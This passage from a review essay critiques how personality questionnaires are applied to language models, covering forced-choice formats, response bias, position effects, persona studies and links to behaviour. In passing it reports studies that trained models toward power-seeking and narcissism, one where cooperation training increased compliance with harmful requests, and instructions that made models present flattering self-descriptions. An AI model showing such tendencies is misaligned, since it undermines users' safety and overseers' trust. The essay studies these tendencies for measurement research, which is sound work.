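The researchers also measured recovery, the correlation between the personas' intended trait levels and the estimated ones. A questionnaire that measured nothing would show no shift either, so low shifts are useful only if recovery is good. Recovery was often lower with forced choice than with ratings, but for most models it stayed at or above 0.50. The researchers consider 0.50 or more acceptable and 0.70 or more strong.

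### Why the pairs hide a general shift

The optimisation program had to make between 40% and 60% of the pairs mixed in keying. The final questionnaire has the minimum, 12 mixed pairs out of 30, and those 12 are the only pairs that include a neuroticism statement. The program paired a forward-keyed neuroticism statement, such as "Often feel blue", with a reverse-keyed statement from another trait, such as "Don't put my mind on the task at hand".

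These pairs are mixed only because neuroticism is the one trait whose high end is undesirable. If we rename it emotional stability and reverse its keying, "Often feel blue" becomes a reverse-keyed statement, and the two statements in each of the 30 pairs are keyed in the same direction. Requiring mixed pairs therefore adds no information about the overall level of the five traits in the desirable direction. Schulte and colleagues had warned that inverting a trait this way only moves the problem.

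This weakens the main result, because the fake-good instruction asks for a kind of change that such pairs hardly detect. If a model raises emotional stability and the other four traits by the same amount, the difference within each pair stays the same, apart from small effects of unequal loadings. The trait estimates would then barely change, even though the model was describing a much more admirable person.

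The average shift could also be near zero if faking erased the differences between personas. If a model under the fake-good instruction gave every persona the same ideal profile, equally high on all five desirable traits, the forced-choice estimates would be close to zero for every persona, because the traits would no longer differ. The personas' intended levels also average about zero, so the average change would be close to zero. The correlation between intended and estimated levels in the fake-good condition would reveal this problem. Okada and colleagues define recovery for both conditions, but they compare shift only with recovery in the honest condition.

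Good recovery under honest instructions does not show that the questionnaire measures absolute levels. Imagine a test that measures perfectly how each of a persona's traits differs from that persona's own average, but gives no information about the average. With k traits that have an average correlation of r, its recovery would be:

recovery = √[(1 − r) × (k − 1) ÷ k]

The researchers drew the personas from a distribution in which the average correlation between the five traits is 0.31 when all are scored in the desirable direction. The formula gives a recovery of 0.74, which is above the threshold for strong recovery. The observed recovery is therefore compatible with a questionnaire that measures only the shape of the profile.

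The shape of a trait profile may be enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a model's conscientiousness exceeds its extraversion relative to other respondents. But it can't show whether one model is better than another on all five traits, which safety auditors often need to know.

Mixed pairs could be matched for desirability if both statements were neutral. But only four of the 60 chosen statements have desirability ratings between 4 and 6, and all four are reverse-keyed. One is "Don't talk a lot", rated 4.98. A researcher would have to write new, neutral forward-keyed statements.

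### Other limits of the comparison

The study concerns social desirability and does not test how well forced choice removes acquiescence. Its rating questionnaire is already nearly balanced. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism each have seven forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed statements, extraversion has five and seven, and openness has eight and four. An ordinary average of the recoded answers would reduce the size of a uniform bias by two thirds for openness and by five sixths for the other traits. Acquiescence therefore had little chance to distort the trait scores, which left little for forced choice to correct.

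To test for acquiescence, researchers could give the same models a rating questionnaire with only forward-keyed statements and a forced-choice version of it. If response bias explains much of the difference between the models' rating profiles, the forced-choice profiles should be closer to those from a balanced scale than the rating profiles are.

Forced choice was at a disadvantage in recovery because it produced 30 answers for each persona, compared with 60 ratings. As a rough guide, halving the length of a rating scale with a recovery of 0.90 lowers its recovery to about 0.83. Having fewer answers may also have reduced the standardised shifts, which are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, because noise increases that standard deviation. Okada and colleagues acknowledge the unequal number of answers and recommend comparing formats with the same number.

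Two of the nine models that took the test supplied the desirability ratings, so the matching may work best for those two. Their ratings agreed almost perfectly with each other and, on a separate set of 100 adjectives, correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. This is good evidence that the models' ratings reflect what people find desirable, but the human comparison did not include the questionnaire's own statements.

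Admitting to one statement may also look worse than admitting to another with the same rating. "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself" are at the bottom of the scale, with ratings of 1.00 and 1.02. A respondent trying to make a good impression might much rather admit to disliking themselves than to cruelty. Asking raters directly which statement in each pair makes the better impression would detect such differences.

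The personas supply the traits that the questionnaire then recovers. A model that reads "You are very anxious" and reports worrying shows that it can turn a description into answers. Recovering the trait is therefore not evidence about the model's own profile. The fake-good instruction is also artificial, since a competent actor playing someone who wants to impress an employer should give flattering answers. The shift in scores measures how easily an instruction can distort them. Salecha and colleagues studied how desirable the answers are without such an instruction, which could be quite different.

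### The same comparison in people

Kreitchmann and colleagues compared the two formats in 558 Spanish psychology students, who answered the same 60 statements as ratings and as 30 pairs. A third of the pairs combined a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed statement. The researchers measured emotional stability instead of neuroticism, so these mixed pairs provided information about absolute trait levels but were also easier to fake.

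They also analysed the ratings with a statistical model with factors for acquiescence and social desirability. Ignoring both biases gave the weakest evidence of validity, but neither correction was clearly better than the other. In the rating model, the desirability factor seemed to absorb part of agreeableness. The forced-choice scores were considerably less reliable, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire would need more pairs.

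The results for university entrance grades were mixed too. Openness correlated more strongly with grades when using corrected ratings than when using uncorrected ratings or forced choice. With forced choice, grades correlated more with conscientiousness, as they usually do in larger reviews. Only 85 students in this analysis reported their grades, so these differences are uncertain.

The students had no reason to fake, so forced choice's main advantage, resistance to faking, did not apply. Models may give flattering answers even without an instruction to fake good, so the two methods could compare differently for them.

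### Blocks of three without a latent model

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used forced choice without personas. The study asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, how similar each statement was to their nature as an AI. All six are now several generations old. The 120 statements came from a shorter version of the IPIP-NEO-300, and the models first rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 10.

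The researchers assembled five tests, each dividing the 120 statements into 40 blocks of three. The statements in a block measured different traits, and their desirability ratings were within two points of each other, a much looser match than in the pairs described above. The models ranked the statements in each block from most to least similar to themselves, once for each of the six possible orders of the statements, and the researchers averaged the results.

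For a forward-keyed statement, first place earned the trait 1 point, second place 0 and third place −1. For a reverse-keyed statement, the signs were the opposite. Li and colleagues did not use item response theory, so the scores remain largely ipsative. In a block whose statements are all desirable or all undesirable, the three scores add up to zero once neuroticism is reversed. If every block were like this, the totals would have to satisfy:

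openness + conscientiousness + extraversion + agreeableness = neuroticism

For example, a model that scored −1 for openness, +5 for conscientiousness, +2 for agreeableness and −2 for neuroticism would have to score −8 for extraversion. Some blocks may break this constraint because their items are only loosely matched for desirability, but it still affects how we should read the results.

In both formats, most models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion. Extraversion was much lower under forced choice than on the rating scale. Li and colleagues suggest that this reflects what the models are really like, since a language model has no social needs. But once a model ranks conscientious, agreeable and calm statements highly, the scoring forces a low score on another trait. A Thurstonian analysis of the same rankings would not fully fix this,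 because the blocks have the same keying problem as matched pairs.

The paper concludes that forced choice distinguishes the models better, but its main example suggests the opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a very different profile from the other models on the rating scale but a similar one under forced choice, so the new format made the models look more alike. Forced choice did separate traits within a model, a contrast that ipsative scores naturally emphasise. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal on the rating scale, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in the rankings.

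### Two measures of consistency

Li and colleagues also report a consistency index for each format. For ratings, they take the difference between the forward mean and the recoded reverse mean of each trait, ignoring its sign, divide it by 7 and subtract the result from 1. They then average over the traits. In the response model, the difference is twice the bias, so we can convert the index into an average bias:

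size of bias = 3.5 × (1 − rating consistency)

| | Rating consistency | Implied size of bias | Forced-choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.333 | 2.33 | 0.824 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.853 | 0.51 | 0.784 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.777 | 0.78 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.733 | 0.93 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.668 | 1.16 | 0.901 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.701 | 1.05 | 0.928 |

On this seven-point scale, the largest possible bias is 3, so Llama-3.1-8B gave almost the same extreme answer to opposite items. The index averages over traits without cancelling positive and negative differences. This avoids a weakness of Sühr and colleagues' pooled index, but it does not show the direction of the bias. The index also includes real differences in content. For example, all statements about cooperation and morality are reverse-keyed, while all those about anxiety and cheerfulness are forward-keyed.

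The forced-choice index, unlike the rating index, measures how often a model puts two statements in the same relative order across the six presentations of a block. Random rankings would score about 0.66 on average, and a model that always ranked the statements in the order listed would score 0.50. GLM-4-9B's 0.784 is therefore not far above chance. On the rating index, a model that answers 4 to everything scores a perfect 1, and one that answers at random scores close to 1. The higher forced-choice values in five of the six models do not show that the format is more reliable.

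The claim that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature has a similar problem. The researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but only for the forced-choice tests, so we cannot tell whether forced choice is more stable than ratings. In the forced-choice tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 stayed stable throughout, whereas the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B fell above 0.7. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o also had noticeably different trait scores at these temperatures.

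### Position bias

Position bias varies greatly between models and tasks. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared pairs of statements in both orders for two political science replications. Reversing the order changed its choice in about 9% of pairs, and the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.98. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses older models' choices between texts written by people and texts written by models. The share of choices decided by position ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%.

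Matching statements for desirability could increase position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position mattered most when the two options were close in utility. If a model without a persona chooses mainly by desirability, matched pairs will be close to ties by design, and position may decide many of them.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model always picks "A" regardless of the order of the options. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which estimates language models' preferences from forced choices, interprets this as a way to express indifference when the format does not allow a tie. On this view, averaging over both orders gives the right result, since an indifferent model should choose each option half the time. The paper also found that order effects become rarer in larger models.

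Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, argue that the average can be misleading. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values and collected 20 answers to each dilemma in each order. They counted a dilemma as position-locked if the most common answer was the same letter in both orders. If a model chose at random, about 34% of the dilemmas would be position-locked.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas when the researchers used software that limited its reasoning, and on four with reasoning enabled. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 dilemmas in Anthropic's command-line tool, seven through the company's programming interface, and four with reasoning enabled. As the models became locked on fewer dilemmas, they began to favour one side of the dilemmas. DeepSeek rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on an index where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means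 always choosing the same side.

The same models had clear preferences under other conditions, which is evidence against treating every position-locked answer as a sign of indifference. It doesn't show that the answers given with reasoning are the models' real values, and Won and colleagues don't claim that it does. They recommend reporting the share of position-locked items alongside any counterbalanced score. In a personality test, a model whose answers were all position-locked would score about average on every trait, just as a model that agrees with everything scores at the midpoint of a balanced scale.

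Okada and colleagues randomised which statement appeared on the left so that position would not consistently favour one trait. However, they showed each persona each pair in only one order under each instruction, so they cannot identify pairs where the model would choose the same position in either order. Li and colleagues used six orders, which makes this check possible.

Letting models answer "about the same" could help settle the disagreement over indifference. Researchers could first find the pairs on which a model chooses the same position in both orders, then present those pairs again with a tie allowed. If the model was indifferent, it should now choose the tie. If it still chooses the same position in both orders, it more likely has a preference for that position.

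## Whether a coherent trait structure remains after correction

Balanced keying and forced choice can remove a uniform response bias from a score, but what remains may not be a trait. If it is a trait, the items that measure it should vary together even when half of them are reverse-keyed, and the same factors should appear when researchers repeat the analysis on other models. The scores should also predict what a model does outside the questionnaire.

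The 56-model panel of Meyer and colleagues failed the first of these tests, because its consistency was close to zero on balanced instruments. But that result concerns differences between models, and researchers have also looked for structure in other kinds of variation. Items vary together only if the trait varies across respondents, so what a factor means depends on what makes the respondents differ.

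| Respondents | What makes them differ | What a clear trait factor would show |
|---|---|---|
| Many models without personas | Their training | The models differ in the trait |
| One model with many personas | The descriptions | The model turns descriptions into consistent answers |
| One model, many runs | Random sampling | The model's answers shift together from run to run |
| Altered versions of one model | Added training or prompts | Changing one tendency also changes others |

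Stability within one model is separate from trait structure. If a model gives identical answers on every run, those answers have no variance for a factor analysis to explain, but the model could still have a definite trait.

### Personas and the skill of following a description

The most favourable evidence comes from persona prompts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The models answered two personality questionnaires, which differed in length and theoretical tradition, and 11 tests of related characteristics. The researchers could therefore check validity as well as reliability, because a trait's scores should agree between the two questionnaires and relate to the other tests in the expected way. According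 to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), reliability and validity were high for 8 of the 18 models.

This is stronger evidence than a high alpha on a single questionnaire. But the differences between respondents came from random persona descriptions, and Jung and colleagues point out that the results could depend on which descriptions the researchers chose.

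A simple model shows what such results can reveal about the language model itself. Let f be how closely it follows a description, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

score = (1 − f) × default level + f × described level + noise

The default level is the same for every persona, so it adds nothing to the differences between their scores. If D is the variance of the described levels and N is the variance of the noise, the variance of the scores is f² × D + N. Two models with default levels of 2 and 4 on conscientiousness would therefore produce the same correlations and factors if they followed descriptions equally well.

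The default level does affect the average score. With f = 0.8, the two models' averages over the same personas would differ by (1 − 0.8) × (4 − 2) = 0.4 points. Researchers could use this difference, measured with balanced keying, to compare the models themselves. However, the difference shrinks as models get better at following descriptions. When f is 1, the factor structure would be clearest, but the difference would be zero and researchers could learn nothing about the models themselves from the scores.

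A description rarely mentions every trait the questionnaire measures, so the model also has to infer the rest. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that one model has the knowledge to do this in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They used 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters to calculate how strongly each pair of 385 traits goes together in people's impressions. Then they had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct act out both extremes of each trait, such as joyful and miserable, in the same scenarios. They subtracted the model's average activations at one extreme from those at the other to get a direction for each trait.

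The similarities between these directions correlated at 0.77 with the human associations between traits. The prompts named famous characters, so the correlation could have reflected what the model learned about those characters in training. When the prompts described only the trait, the correlation fell from 0.775 to 0.635 on the 220 traits where the two methods could be compared, so most of the agreement did not depend on the names.

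The human ratings are impressions of fictional characters, not measurements of real people, and Geng and colleagues studied only one fairly small model. Still, a model with this knowledge can infer that a miserable character is probably not very trusting, and then answer a questionnaire consistently without being miserable or distrustful itself. We should read factors found across personas as evidence of this skill unless the researchers have separated out the model's own contribution.

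### Four hundred runs of the same model

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, found much less structure, but they did not use personas. They collected 401 responses each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, varying only the temperature, between 0 and 1. After removing invalid responses, they compared the remaining 387 to 401 per model with answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom.

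One questionnaire was the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits with ten items each. Five are versions of the Big Five, and the sixth is honesty-humility, the tendency to be sincere and modest. The other had 42 items about dark traits such as sadism and entitlement. The researchers recoded the reverse-keyed answers before the analysis.

GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items on every run, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items were too weakly related for factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor structure fitted human answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software estimated some correlations between factors to be above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution.

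An exploratory analysis suggested seven factors for people, seven for GPT-4 and five for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In people, the items mostly grouped as the theory predicts, but the models' items grouped differently. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure the same traits in people and models, and that the traits may not exist in models.

The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. If a model has a fixed conscientiousness of 4.5 and random sampling adds independent noise to each answer, the trait does not vary across runs, so the items do not correlate and no factor appears, even though the trait is strong and stable. The same would happen if one person with a fixed personality filled in the questionnaire 400 times and occasionally marked the wrong answer. Peereboom and colleagues note that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual, so they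 assume that a model resembles a population.

Varying the temperature can also create a factor of its own. As the temperature rises, answers to an item the model usually rates 5 can only move down, and answers to one it usually rates 1 can only move up. Items with the same usual answer would then vary together across the 401 temperatures, whichever traits they measure. The study is good evidence against using human scoring rules on repeated runs, but we cannot infer from it whether models have stable traits.

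### Differences between models in word ratings

Both designs leave open whether models differ in anything more than response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, examined this without a personality questionnaire. Ten open-weight models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales from earlier human research, such as how arousing, concrete or funny a word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at temperature 1.0, which gave about 74.9 million ratings.

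The researchers described each rating as a sum, separately for each scale:

rating = overall average + consensus about the word + model's bias + model's judgement of that word + noise

The consensus is how far the word's average rating is from the overall average. The bias is how far a model's ratings are above or below other models' ratings across all words. The fourth term is specific to one model and one word. For example, a model might rate "harbour" as more exciting than its bias and the consensus would predict. The five repetitions make it possible to distinguish this term from noise, because a real judgement should recur.

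On average, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance, model-specific judgements for 16.9%, and bias and noise for the remaining 51%. The share of model-specific judgements ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. Kriegmair and Wulff then simulated data without model-specific judgements and repeated the analysis 100 times for each scale. The upper bound of the share that arose by chance was below 0.033%, far below the observed values.

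Removing a model's average bias does not remove every response style. Suppose Model A rates two words 6 and 4, and Model B rates them 7 and 3. Both models average 5, so neither has an average bias, and the consensus ratings are 6.5 and 3.5. Model B is 0.5 above the consensus on the first word and 0.5 below it on the second. The analysis counts these differences as judgements about the words, although Model B may simply use more of the scale.

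A misread scale would have the same effect. On the arousal scale, 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm, an order that models might be prone to reverse. If some models treated 9 as excited, their ratings would depart from the consensus on nearly every word. This could partly explain why arousal had the second-highest share of model-specific judgements, 22.6%. Comparing each model's arousal ratings with the human ones would reveal such reversals.

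The second analysis is less vulnerable to these problems. Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether a model's word-specific judgements on 13 scales predict its judgements on the fourteenth. They measured accuracy by R² and compared it with the accuracy of predictions from the other nine models' judgements:

specificity ratio = R² from the model's own judgements ÷ average R² from other models' judgements

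A ratio above 1 means that a model's own judgements predict better. The ratio was between 1.74 and 3.43 for the ten models. With the original ratings, which include consensus and bias, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49.

If the word-specific differences came only from how much of the scale each model uses, every model's deviations would be a multiple of the consensus. One model's deviations would then predict another's about as well as its own, and the ratio would be close to 1. The observed ratios therefore suggest that some of the differences are particular to each model. The ratios do not show how strong this pattern is, since R² values of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same ratio as 0.60 and 0.30.

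These results are the best evidence here that models have stable individual differences that a uniform bias cannot explain. But a distinctive pattern of word ratings is not the same as a trait such as conscientiousness or neuroticism, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether it predicts behaviour. The morality scale was the only one that asked models how much they agreed with a statement, and its bias was unusually large. This is weak evidence, from a single scale, that the agreement format used in many questionnaires itself encourages response bias.

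### Models altered on purpose

Another way to obtain variation is to change a model deliberately. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 propensities, or tendencies in behaviour, such as narcissism, cooperation and power-seeking. They tried to raise each one in three starting models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods, though not all of them on every model:

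- a system prompt that asked for the behaviour
- eight example answers in the prompt
- further training on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for answers that showed more of the behaviour

For a few propensities, they also trained models in the opposite direction. They then measured every propensity in each altered model. The model answered ordinary questions in its own words, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Because the model did not rate statements about itself, acquiescence in the usual sense could not affect these scores.

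The researchers factor-analyzed the 19 propensities closest to human personality concepts, treating 73 to 89 altered versions of each starting model as respondents. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance. The table shows the average loadings of the propensities that define these factors.

| Factor | Strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| First | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81) |
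| Second | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| Third | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

To check whether the factors were the same in all three starting models, Hunter and colleagues used Tucker's congruence coefficient. If a and b are the loadings of the same propensity on two factors, it is:

congruence = sum of (a × b) ÷ √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

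A congruence of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern, and researchers usually treat 0.85 or more as the same factor. Each factor had a congruence of at least 0.92 with the average of the other two models. For random data, the 95th percentile was 0.58.

The replication is impressive, but the population is artificial. Researchers made the altered models differ by pushing them in chosen directions, so the factors describe which behaviours change together under those pushes. Released models may differ in other ways. The three starting models were also pushed in the same kinds of ways, with the same example answers, and two belong to the same family. An example of narcissistic writing may also sound power-hungry, which would link the two propensities in every model trained on it. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of their examples from the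 properties of the models.

Factor analysis also hides the direction of an effect. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standardised units, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. A correlation between the two propensities combines both effects into one number. Across all pairs, the effect of training one propensity on another correlated only 0.18 with the reverse effect.

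The number of factors is uncertain too. A comparison with random data supported three factors in the two Qwen models and four in Nemotron. When the researchers used only the versions further trained towards a propensity (14 to 18 per model), the same comparison supported only one or two factors. Some of the structure may also come from using a single judge. If the judge gives arrogant-sounding answers high scores for narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence, these scores will form a factor even if the behaviours are distinct. A second judge gave very similar scores (a correlation of 0.92), but it may have the same bias.

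The factors only partly resemble human personality. The observed side effects of training correlated at 0.32 with predictions based on how traits correlate in people. In people, cooperation is part of agreeableness, but training these models to cooperate lowered their agreeableness by 0.52 units and made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Neuroticism did not form its own factor but loaded at −0.43 on the second factor. Further training on example answers did not raise neuroticism in any of the three starting models, although reinforcement learning did. The study therefore supports some coherent structure in behaviour, though not the Big Five.

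### Questionnaire answers and replies to everyday questions

The first direct comparison with behaviour comes from Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave eight open-weight models four questionnaires, a long and a short one for Schwartz's ten values and a long and a short one for the Big Five, and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

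To measure behaviour, Song and colleagues used 104 real questions people had asked a chatbot or an advice forum, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value or trait if these ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores for it. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each reply was for a model. If a model's replies reflect the same priorities as its questionnaire answers, the replies that express its highest-scoring values should be the most probable.

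| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and short value questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Long value questionnaire and replies | 0.31 |
| Short value questionnaire and replies | 0.28 |
| Long and short Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Long Big Five questionnaire and replies | 0.26 |
| Short Big Five questionnaire and replies | 0.11 |

The short questionnaire in each pair is largely an abridgement of the long one, so the agreement between the two is a high benchmark. But the correlations between the questionnaires and the replies are low in themselves. Centring could not raise these correlations for values, because it leaves the order of the values unchanged.

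The measure of behaviour is also biased, because it usually gives longer replies lower scores. The researchers scored each reply by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments), which are negative. At an average of −1.5 per token, a reply of 60 tokens scores −90 and one of 80 tokens scores −120, regardless of the values they express. When the researchers divided the scores by length, the gap between the two kinds of comparison remained statistically significant, so length alone does not explain it. Comparing each reply only with the other four replies to the same question would also remove differences between questions.

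Song and colleagues next examined whether items for the same trait received similar scores within one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues studied correlations across models. On average, the trait an item measures explained 49% of the variation in scores on the long Big Five questionnaire, compared with 9% by chance. For values, the figures were 53% and 23%. This structure disappeared in the probabilities of the replies. But even with the human similarity ratings, values explained only 8.4% of the variation between replies, compared with 2.3% by chance, so there was little structure to find in the replies.

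One explanation is that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures. To test this, the researchers rewrote the items with less obvious clues. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24% on the Big Five questionnaire, and it declined in all eight models. For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, and it declined in only five of the eight.

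The rewritten items support this explanation, but the rewriting changed more than just the clues. For example, being talkative is fairly neutral, while continuing to talk after everyone else has finished sounds tiresome. Some of the decline could come from such changes in desirability, or from the new items measuring the trait less well. If people answer the new items as consistently as the old ones, the clues are the better explanation.

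The same gap between questionnaires and replies appeared when models took on personas. Song and colleagues asked seven models to answer as, for instance, a young or a right-wing person, then compared the changes in values with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the patterns are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.60 for the long value questionnaire, 0.47 for the short one and −0.03 for the replies.

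Personas can still affect behaviour. In Hunter and colleagues' study, system prompts that asked for a specific propensity increased it in the models' written answers in 46 of 48 cases. Those prompts stated the desired behaviour, whereas a demographic persona requires the model to infer its character's values. The two studies also measured behaviour differently. A direct test would use both kinds of persona and score the replies in the same way.

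### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and compared their answers with their behaviour in more consequential tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in whether they described themselves as white or Black. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

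Across models, scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness with hostile sexism (openly negative views of women) at −0.37.

A shared response bias could produce the second correlation. The morality questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so a uniform bias remains in full in the authority score. In the benevolent sexism scale, 3 of 11 items are reverse-keyed, which leaves 45% of the bias. Models that lean towards high answers would therefore score higher on both. But the same bias would make fairness and hostile sexism correlate positively, whereas the observed correlation is negative. This suggests that the models responded to the content of the items.

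The correlations between questionnaire scores and scores on the behavioural tasks were negative or only weakly positive for all the attitudes studied. They were negative for sexism and racism, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show more prejudice in the tasks. Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires can mislead developers about how a model will behave.

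The correlations are based on 16 models, because a seventeenth could not follow the task instructions. At that sample size, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could miss a moderate one. The questionnaire scores also depended partly on the order of the answer options. When the researchers reversed that order, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers about sexism, and Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers about racism.

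The tasks may not measure prejudice equally well in every model either. In the housing task, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users was 0.01 for the smallest Gemma model and 2.56 for a Gemma model twelve times as large. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap rose steadily with model size, from 0.86 to 3.21. A small model that has little information about the neighbourhoods may recommend them almost at random and so appear fair. If larger models also recognise and reject prejudiced statements more reliably, differences in ability alone would produce a negative correlation between the questionnaire and the task.

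The list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female when the letters are scored, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman will usually contain more words from the list than an otherwise identical letter about a man. This inflates one of the five categories that make up the sexism score.

These flaws make the negative correlations hard to interpret, but evidence that the questionnaires predict behaviour is still missing. Neither behaviour study tested scores that were fully corrected for acquiescence. This omission could matter more for Jung and colleagues' comparisons between models than for Song and colleagues' rankings within models.

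### Are human tests worth correcting?

Researchers who want to keep using human questionnaires can argue that critics have mostly tested these questionnaires under poor conditions. Many of the studies used uncorrected scores, weak models or repeated runs that contain no real differences. The leading models in Shao and colleagues' study had stable profiles that a uniform bias could not explain. Human questionnaires also allow comparison with people, while a new test would have to establish a basis for that comparison from scratch.

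This position lacks a demonstration that a corrected score predicts behaviour. Researchers could look for one by giving balanced questionnaires to the altered models in Hunter and colleagues' study, using versions that clearly differ in narcissism or cooperation, and checking whether the scores follow the behaviour. The nearest existing result is discouraging. Song and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models and found that training changed both the questionnaire answers and the probabilities of the replies, but the values that changed in one did not match those that changed in the other (an average cosine similarity of −0.10).

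A narrower position is that human questionnaires are suitable only for personas. Researchers who want a model to imitate survey respondents or characters need to measure how well it follows a description. The evidence for this use is better. Besides the results for 8 of 18 models, forced-choice scores recovered much of the personality that Okada and colleagues had described, and models reproduced the human circle of values when given suitable prompts. Researchers still need to check behavior outside the questionnaire, because a persona that answers convincingly may not act accordingly. Evidence about personas also does not support claims about the model's own personality.

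In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that a human test score can't be interpreted as the same trait in a language model unless the test has been validated for models. Psychologists base such tests on theories about people and calibrate them on a particular human population, so the paper considers it a category error to assume that they measure the same thing in a model. On this view, better keying can't solve the problem, because it removes acquiescence bias from the score without showing that an item such as "I keep my cool" refers to anything in a model.

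This argument is stronger if models can recognise what a test measures. In Song and colleagues' study, they could often tell which trait or value a questionnaire item measured. Their average accuracy scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the everyday replies. A test built for models could use situations that do not reveal its purpose, and measure tendencies that matter in deployment, such as power-seeking, instead of enjoyment of parties.

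This position has the best support for claims about how a model will behave, since the clearest replicated structure comes from behaviour rather than self-description. But a new test needs validation as much as an old one. The pronouns in the reference letters, the length of the replies and the habits of a judge can all distort a behavioural score. Researchers could use reverse-keyed items to check the judge, by asking it to rate the same answer for "cares about the user" and for "is indifferent to the user". A judge that gives both descriptions high scores has its own response bias.
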